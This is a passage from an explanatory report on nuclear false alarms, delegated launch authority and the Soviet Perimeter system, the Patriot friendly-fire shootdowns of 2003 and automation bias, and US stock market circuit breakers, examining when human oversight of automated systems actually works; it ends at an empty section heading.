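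Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a real object. On 3 October 1979 a west coast radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, recorded that the radar identified it, with high confidence, as a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He noted that under the rules the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but the officer considered it and decided not to.

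On 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The US military raised the readiness of its bombers, and the threat assessment conference call ended after five minutes.

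### 9 November 1979: test data on live screens

NORAD's own computers triggered the other two conferences. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The sensors had detected nothing. Test software had simulated the attack, and its data had reached the live displays.

The data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), which contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, gives less than six minutes for that decision.

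In that time ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that the military had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown wrote in a secret memorandum within two weeks, so he had less reason to play down the alert than he would have had in public, but he was defending a system his own department ran.

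Sensor data exposed the error because some of it reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, without passing through NORAD's computers. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, while the radars were working normally and showed none. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed such discrepancies in less than a minute.

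Brown immediately barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate centre, at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the incident but had not received the money.

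Nobody established exactly what had gone wrong. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that investigators had failed to reproduce the fault in four months, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack warning, with zeroes for the number of missiles. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeroes with 2s.

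On 28 May Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The next false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

| Time since first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
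| Under 2 min | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 min | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 min | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 32 min | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 min | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers had several clues. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the command posts' screens showed different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the command centres recognised the error within two to three minutes. NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers, because its data arrived by another route. This helped expose the fault, but it also meant NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to everyone else.

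Ending the alert took much longer than recognising the error. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggers precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

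The order to the bomber crews was a pre-delegated response, like a railway's decision to brake. Bombers need time to escape an attack on their bases, so Strategic Air Command raised the bombers' readiness on any missile warning, however doubtful. If the warning proved false, the crews could switch off their engines. Senior civilian and military leaders would have had to make further decisions before the bombers were sent to attack.

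On 6 June NORAD tried to reproduce the fault by running its system in the same configuration as three days earlier. The fault recurred, and the system again sent false warnings to live command posts. A program that engineers had installed after 3 June to catch the error missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Strategic Air Command ended this alert after 17 minutes. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the Department of Defense mentions only a missile display conference that day.

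NORAD switched to a backup computer and then changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It also added checks on outgoing messages and a screen that showed what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data before alerting the bombers. This was meant to avoid needless alerts, but it left the bombers less time to escape. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

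Former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Odom called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski planned to ring the president, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to the November 1979 false alarm, while Kimball dates them to the one on 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because the hour fits, the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, and Odom wrote that he had monitored that night's conference call.

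### 26 September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellites

In the Soviet case, the satellites themselves signalled a missile launch from the United States shortly after midnight, and within minutes the total had reached five. bad.technology, a website about technical failures, attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which looked like missile exhaust to the satellites' infrared sensors.

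Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge the warning while sirens sounded and his team came close to panic. Ground radars could not confirm an attack until minutes later, so he could not make the quick comparison that American officers had made. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that the United States would open a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. The radars later showed nothing unusual.

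Accounts of what Petrov did next differ. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he breached his instructions by deciding not to report the launches to his superiors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he told his commander that the system was giving false information, although he was far from certain. Both accounts can be true if he reported a malfunction rather than an attack. In that case, his superiors knew about the alarm and could have questioned his judgement, so he wasn't the only safeguard.

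The claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war also assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on warning. If they meant to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, mistakenly reporting an attack would have led to more checks before any launch. His decision was still brave, because he had little evidence and an error could have been disastrous.

The Soviet state reprimanded Petrov for failing to fill in his logbook and kept the incident secret for years. The changes engineers made to the satellites afterwards are less well documented than the American repairs.

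### 25 January 1995: a Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russia's radars correctly detected a rocket, but at first it resembled a missile from a submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Kimball recounts that the warning led Russian officers to activate President Yeltsin's nuclear command system. They kept tracking the rocket for several minutes, until they could tell that it was not heading for Russia.

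Analysts disagree about how close this came to a launch. Some stress that Yeltsin had only minutes to decide and had the means of ordering a nuclear strike in front of him. Others argue that activating the system merely connected him with his advisers, and that a single rocket in peacetime gave them little reason to fire. The activation alone can't settle the dispute, because we can't tell from it what the advisers told Yeltsin or whether he considered a launch. The remedy was to get launch notices to the radar operators. Better sensors would not have prevented the alarm, since the existing ones had worked.

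### Hawaii, 13 January 2018: no message to cancel the alert

On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook one of its drills for a real attack. The employee sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill", although no sensor had detected anything.

Officials learned within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had not prepared a message to cancel the alert. Its correction reached phones 38 minutes after the warning. A missile from North Korea would have reached Hawaii in about 20 minutes. The agency later prepared a cancellation message and required a second person to approve alerts.

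Many people had good reason to believe the warning, because North Korea had tested intercontinental missiles the year before.

### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

How far to believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Let *q* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then

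*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm a year, so *f* is 1/365. An alarm then has about a 0.04 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 per cent, an alarm from the same detector has about a 78 per cent chance of being real.

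A second sensor helps, but it doesn't remove the difference. Suppose radar should have seen the missiles by now, misses one attack in ten, and shows nothing:

| Chance of attack that day | Probability of attack after the alarm | Probability if radar then shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 27% |

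These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack. They show why an officer can reasonably assume a fault in peacetime, and why doing so would be dangerous in a crisis. In November 1979, tension between the two countries was low enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

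People also recognised false alarms when tension was high. The alarms of June 1980 came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Petrov's came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. In both cases the content of the warning gave people a reason to doubt it. Petrov doubted his because it showed only a few missiles, but that reasoning would fail against an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at leaders or communications.

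The false-alarm rate can also change. The faulty chip produced three false alarms in ten days. At that rate, even with a 1 per cent chance of attack, an alarm would be real only about 3 per cent of the time, and officers might dismiss a genuine one. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent such a dismissal. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack after a burst of bad data, since some confusion had persisted even after officers knew the warning was false.

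### What the near misses prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had failed, but people had judged the information correctly and done nothing irrevocable. Brown had similarly found the 1979 episode reassuring overall. An opinion article on Warrior Maven, a military news site, argues that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated because the alarms never led to a missile attack conference. The layers of checks stopped every alarm well short of a launch order.

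GAO was more worried, telling Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* adds that false reports had continued after the repairs. GAO's verdict and the milder one partly concern different things, because forces may start a bomber's engines prematurely without being close to war.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting flaws in the system's design. The June alarms support the second claim, since the chip could cause a false warning only because NORAD's line check used the same format as a real attack warning.

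A further danger is that American precautions can alarm Moscow even while American officers are discovering that their warning is false. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested privately to Carter after the 1979 alarm. In June 1980, when reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might raise their own, a US defence official could not rule it out.

The number of alarms that ended safely is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If all 147 possible threats had been equally hard to judge, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the four threat assessment conferences alone, the upper limit is 53 per cent.

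The cases available for study are those that people survived, because a nuclear war started by a false alarm would have destroyed much of the evidence and many of the people who might have examined it. The absence of such a war is still evidence against a very high risk, since survivors would probably know if one had happened. But a system that caused a war by mistake once in 200 years on average would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting through 65 years without one. Secrecy also distorts the record. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012.

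The kind of fault matters more than the number of cases when judging how well people recognise false alarms. In November 1979 and June 1980, the errors arose after the data had left the sensors, so officers could check the sensors and see that they showed no attack. These two cases are good evidence that people can catch faults in computers and communication lines. They are much weaker evidence about situations where the sensor itself gives a false reading, as in 1983, or where people misinterpret a real rocket, as in 1995. None of the cases tests whether people would recognise a convincing false alarm that appears on several sensors during a severe crisis.

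The warning-centre sergeant imagined by Falcone and colleagues could not make the comparison that exposed the American errors. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so the sergeant could not easily check the software's reasoning either. Hart and Goldwater also wanted warnings to be judged independently, and recommended that the commanders who judge whether an attack is under way should not be responsible for responding to it.

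## Delegating to officers or machines, and what is lost

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the president was alive and officers could reach him. A real attack might kill the president before officers could reach him. The United States prepared for that by giving senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system that could send the launch order from a backup command post.

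### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

Eisenhower began in 1956 by approving the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. In May 1957 he authorized a broader policy, which officials took more than two years to turn into instructions. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified documents, reports that the authority went to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions.

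The attack had to be major, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or an assault on a large US force abroad. According to the National Security Archive, a commander had to make "every effort" to consult the president, as long as this did not endanger the command. The authority lapsed once the commander could reach the president or a successor.

The permitted response depended on where Soviet forces attacked. If they attacked US troops overseas, a commander could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against Soviet territory. If they attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to strike the Soviet Union.

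Commanders had more latitude against bombers high in the air or submarines at sea. In the 1964 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson that in these cases commanders could decide for themselves that contacting the president would take too long. Eisenhower had considered the decision much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. This is consistent with the threshold rule for earthquake alerts, which allows a looser trigger when a mistake would do less harm.

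According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, much of which is still secret, the Atlantic commander had to try all available means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred. Once he had established that communication was impossible, he could assume that one had. This was a weak trigger because, although a real attack probably would cut the lines, a technical fault or sabotage could also cut them.

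The instructions also drew little distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr reads them as allowing the commander in Europe to answer a conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it, partly because US plans for a major war in Europe already called for early nuclear use. He was firmer about withholding the authority from local commanders, and he tightened the wording several times so that nobody would assume it by accident.

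Standing orders can also outlast the thinking behind them. By 1968 the instructions, codenamed "Furtherance", called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Burr (2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*) reports that the orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. That October, President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders, and he agreed the next day. Under the new orders, commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

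A president who survived an attack in 1967 could have decided to spare China, but a commander would have had to disobey his orders to do the same. Secrecy made this flaw harder to find, because even people writing top secret studies of the command system could not freely discuss the advance authority. Johnson also misinformed the public by claiming during the 1964 election campaign that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons, and he never corrected the claim.

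It is unclear whether any of this authority survives. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements did. Burr found in 2012 that the answer was still not public.

### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet system, Perimeter, uses command missiles that carry radio equipment instead of warheads. They can broadcast launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack has destroyed communication lines on the ground. Andrew Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, dates the system's approval to 1974 and its deployment to 1985.

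Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure, mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories:

1. In peacetime, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. After an alarm, the leaders can send a "preliminary command". This connects the system and authorizes a backup post to act under certain conditions, but it doesn't order a launch.
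3. The backup post has to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
4. It can then send the launch order.

Accounts differ on whether the last step is automatic. In the arrangement often called the "Dead Hand", the backup post sends the order automatically once the conditions are met. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, while Brown calls Perimeter semi-automatic. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never operated the automatic mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

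Part of Podvig's evidence is an internal document from 1985, which he published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official in charge of military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had not received enough attention. He would hardly have written that if Perimeter, which entered service the same year, had already been fully automated. But the document doesn't show how much freedom the people at the backup post had, and Podvig says this remains unknown. A more recent claim that Russia has modernized Perimeter, relayed by Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, doesn't settle the question.

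### Does a system like Perimeter make leaders more patient?

Leaders who expect to die in the first strike have a reason to launch on sensor data alone. With Perimeter, they could send the preliminary command and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the backup post would have no grounds to act. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired magazine account in which two Soviet veterans said Perimeter's purpose was to stop hotheaded leaders from launching too early.

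Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, requires evidence of nuclear explosions, so a communications failure alone would not cause a launch. Winnefeld's delayed launch order, by contrast, stands unless the president cancels it.

Critics reply that the system can be wrong too. RAND treats the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. The conditions are also less independent than they look, because once the leaders had sent the preliminary command, a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could satisfy all of them, even if the cause was an accident or a terrorist bomb. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion. Nobody knows whether officers cut off in a bunker would have shown the same restraint, and a machine could withhold a launch only if its designers had anticipated the case.

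The argument for patience is therefore stronger if people staff the backup post. The argument also concerns only the leaders' own behaviour. To deter an American strike on those leaders, the Soviet Union would have had to tell the United States about the system. Belyakov proposed doing so, but Podvig finds that Moscow never tried to explain the basic principles of its procedures.

### Current policy on human control

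Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear use in Lima on 16 November 2024, but their statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and does not include Russia. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The Department of Defense's "in the loop" commitment is broader than either because it also covers informing the president.

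A fully automatic Dead Hand would violate all three commitments. An officer acting on advance authority might not violate the Lima statement, which doesn't specify which human must be in control. A president with two minutes to decide and only a computer's assessment to go on would also satisfy it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries in the Iraq war show how little control an operator may have. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft fly.

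In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them.

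Equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could not check a second, unencrypted identification code because it had not received the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they took to be self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

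After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, so the step added as a safeguard triggered a launch. The interceptor found no missile, but its own seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

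The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the military's main identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Poor data links between air-defence systems could leave a battery "very much alone". The board also criticized Patriot's "largely automatic" operation and the training that taught operators to trust its software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

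Two mistaken shots in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But US batteries made only 11 engagements, and Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft.

### What a person can add

A person can use information that the sensors don't provide. The British inquiry thought a fuller picture of the surrounding air traffic would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

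A person can also doubt the equipment, as Petrov did in 1983, or decline to act even when every condition for action is met. Patriot crews had little basis for doubt. Hawley found that their training did not mention that operational tests had already shown the system sometimes misclassified aircraft.

Someone also has to answer for the result. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. Holding an operator responsible makes sense only if the operator had a realistic chance to act differently. Otherwise it draws attention away from the people who designed the system and the training.

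### Do people actually add it?

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

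The Army did the opposite with Patriot, reducing both the training and the experience of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, according to Hawley. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

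Experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while others had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. Some also followed the aid's advice when the instruments contradicted it. Trained crews might do better than students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real battery.

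Mitchell and colleagues described a related problem in 2026, approval fatigue among users of AI agents. These users must respond constantly, whereas a Patriot crew may wait for days with nothing to do, but both can end up approving what the machine proposes.

For about 20 years, US rules required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot without clearly defining the term. Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

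### When people do worse than the rule

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed him instead. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had a wider view of the traffic than the onboard systems, but it was out of date because he was working alone with degraded equipment and didn't know what the systems had advised.

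Patriot also did well against missiles, the task its automatic mode was suited to. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks defending against a large missile attack requires a high level of automation because people could not keep up.

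The response to the F/A-18 shootdown shows how a strict veto can weaken missile defence. The Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get that permission. Hawley considers that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and it did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at areas Patriot was defending.

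A veto is worth having if it prevents more harm by stopping mistakes than it causes by blocking correct actions. Suppose that in 2003 a person had reviewed all 11 engagements in time, stopping 80 per cent of the mistaken ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. On average, this would have saved 1.6 of the two aircraft and let through 0.9 of the nine missiles. The veto would have been worthwhile unless each missile let through did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as the loss of an aircraft. A missile with a chemical warhead aimed at a crowded base could easily have done that much harm.

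### Telling a real veto from a formal one

The person needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act, as measured in realistic drills. In the Tornado case, the crew had a minute, which was enough to press a button but probably not to check with other units over a relayed radio link.

The person needs evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's conclusion, as officers had in November 1979. A second screen showing the same classification would not have helped them.

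Operators need training on the system's likely mistakes and its modes, including what happens when a launcher returns to ready status. Trainers can test whether operators catch mistakes by planting errors in drills without warning. If a crew stops only 3 of 20 planted errors, its veto is mostly a formality, even if it does well in routine exercises.

The rules must allow operators to refuse, and superiors must not punish a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong. If operators never refuse, even in drills with planted errors, they may not feel free to.

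If any one of these four conditions is weak, the others may not be enough. If each holds nine times in ten, independently of the rest, all four hold about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If there is enough time in only one case in ten, and the other three are unchanged, the figure falls to about 7 per cent.

Where a veto can't meet these conditions, it is safer to treat the system as fully automatic and restrict what it may do. For Patriot, that could have meant basing the criteria for identifying missiles on those Iraq actually had, and routing returning friendly aircraft clear of the batteries.

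## Pausing the whole stock market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady investigated the crash and concluded that the disorder itself had interrupted trading haphazardly. It thought coordinated halts planned in advance would be far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes that passage. The US stock exchanges wrote the report at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, after four market-wide halts in March 2020.

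A market-wide trading halt is automatic, but its purpose is to give people time to decide, whereas a train's automatic brake acts because people would take too long. The SEC approved the first rule in 1988 on the grounds that a pause would let buying and selling come back into balance and give everyone a reasonable chance to notice a large price movement and respond (quoted in Connault, 2020, *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*). *Critical Market Crashes* gives the example of brokers using the pause to ask their clients for new instructions or for more cash to back their borrowing.

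### Why the thresholds moved

The 1988 rule set its triggers in Dow points rather than percentages, so each trigger represented a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. The first trigger, 250 points, was 12 per cent of the index in 1988 but would have been about 3 per cent by October 1997. The exchanges had raised it to 350 points in January 1997, but the increase proved too small.

The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 per cent, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points, and the second trigger closed the market for the day at 3:30.

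SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The second trigger may also have worsened the fall. It was close to the first and would end trading for the day, so investors had a reason to sell as soon as the market reopened.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10 per cent. The flash crash of May 2010 did not trigger a halt, because the Dow dropped only about 9 per cent before rebounding within minutes. The present rule dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies.

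| Rule adopted | Index | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | none |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | none |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or rest of day | 30%: rest of day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of day |

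The rule measures each fall from the previous day's close. The 7 and 13 per cent triggers can each halt trading only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. Trading ends at 4:00, so a halt that began at 3:25 would leave at most 20 minutes to reopen thousands of stocks. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market at any time of day. Under the 1998 rule, the cut-off for the first trigger was 2:30 p.m., so a lower threshold alone would not have stopped the 2010 crash, which began two minutes later.

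### An index that lags the market

The company that runs the S&P 500 recalculates it every second while the market is open. A central data processor compares each value with the three triggers and, if the index has crossed one, signals the exchanges to stop trading.

The index uses the latest trade in each stock, but until a stock has traded that day it uses the previous day's closing price. The index can therefore be out of date just after the market opens at 9:30. Connault, who worked for the stock exchange IEX, examined the effect for 9 March 2020. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down 7 per cent at about 9:10, in pre-market trading. Yet the index was down only 3.6 per cent at 9:30:01 and 5.6 per cent two seconds later. By then only 200 of the 369 index stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange had traded, because the exchange's opening process is partly manual. The index's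 fall reached 7 per cent at 9:34:13. Connault calculates that it would have reached 7 per cent at 9:30:01 if the index had used current prices for every stock.

A trigger based on the fund would have been faster but easier to set off by mistake. On 21 December 2020 a burst of orders drove the fund's price from about $365 to more than $378 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. With this trigger, a similar sudden drop could halt the whole market because of trouble in a single product. The working group preferred the index because one stock's price has little effect on it.

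The index is also a shared component, like the communications link behind the false earthquake alert in Nevada. Three data centres calculate it independently, but one company runs them all. The working group called this a single point of failure and recommended that another organisation calculate the index separately. The company said it intended to arrange this.

### Four halts in March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on four days within ten:

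| | Halt began | After trading resumed | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered somewhat, then fell | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, fell in the last 35 minutes | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −9.8% | −5.2% |

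Each time, the exchanges halted trading in all stocks and funds, more than 9,000 in total, and in about 900,000 series of options. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, so some did not trade for close to half an hour.

The halt reached futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, more slowly. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where S&P 500 futures trade, did not receive the automatic message. Its staff listened to a conference call among the exchanges and stopped trading by hand, about a minute after each trigger. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. CME let those trades stand, whereas the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts. None of the working group's recommendations would have automated CME's step.

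The working group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from six large investment and trading firms. The members and advisers knew the system well, but they were judging rules they had written or traded under.

Their main evidence is that quoted prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. The combined trading volume of the opening and reopening auctions was also about the same as that of the opening auctions in January, so the halts are unlikely to have driven buyers away altogether. However, three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices are often at their most volatile, so some of the calm that followed would probably have come without a halt.

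The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced a lending facility on 17 March, while news of the pandemic changed by the hour. The four halts were part of the same crisis, so they weren't independent tests, and comparing prices before and after them can't isolate the effect of stopping trade.

It is also unclear how many people used the time. Connault points out that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction. He saw batches of orders disappear at once during the 9 March halt, which could mean that traders had stepped in by hand. But he thought only the traders could say whether the pause had helped. The exchanges' paid data feeds kept showing new orders throughout the halt, while the consolidated public feed showed almost nothing, so investors without the paid feeds had little new information to consider.

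### Changes to futures limits and yearly tests

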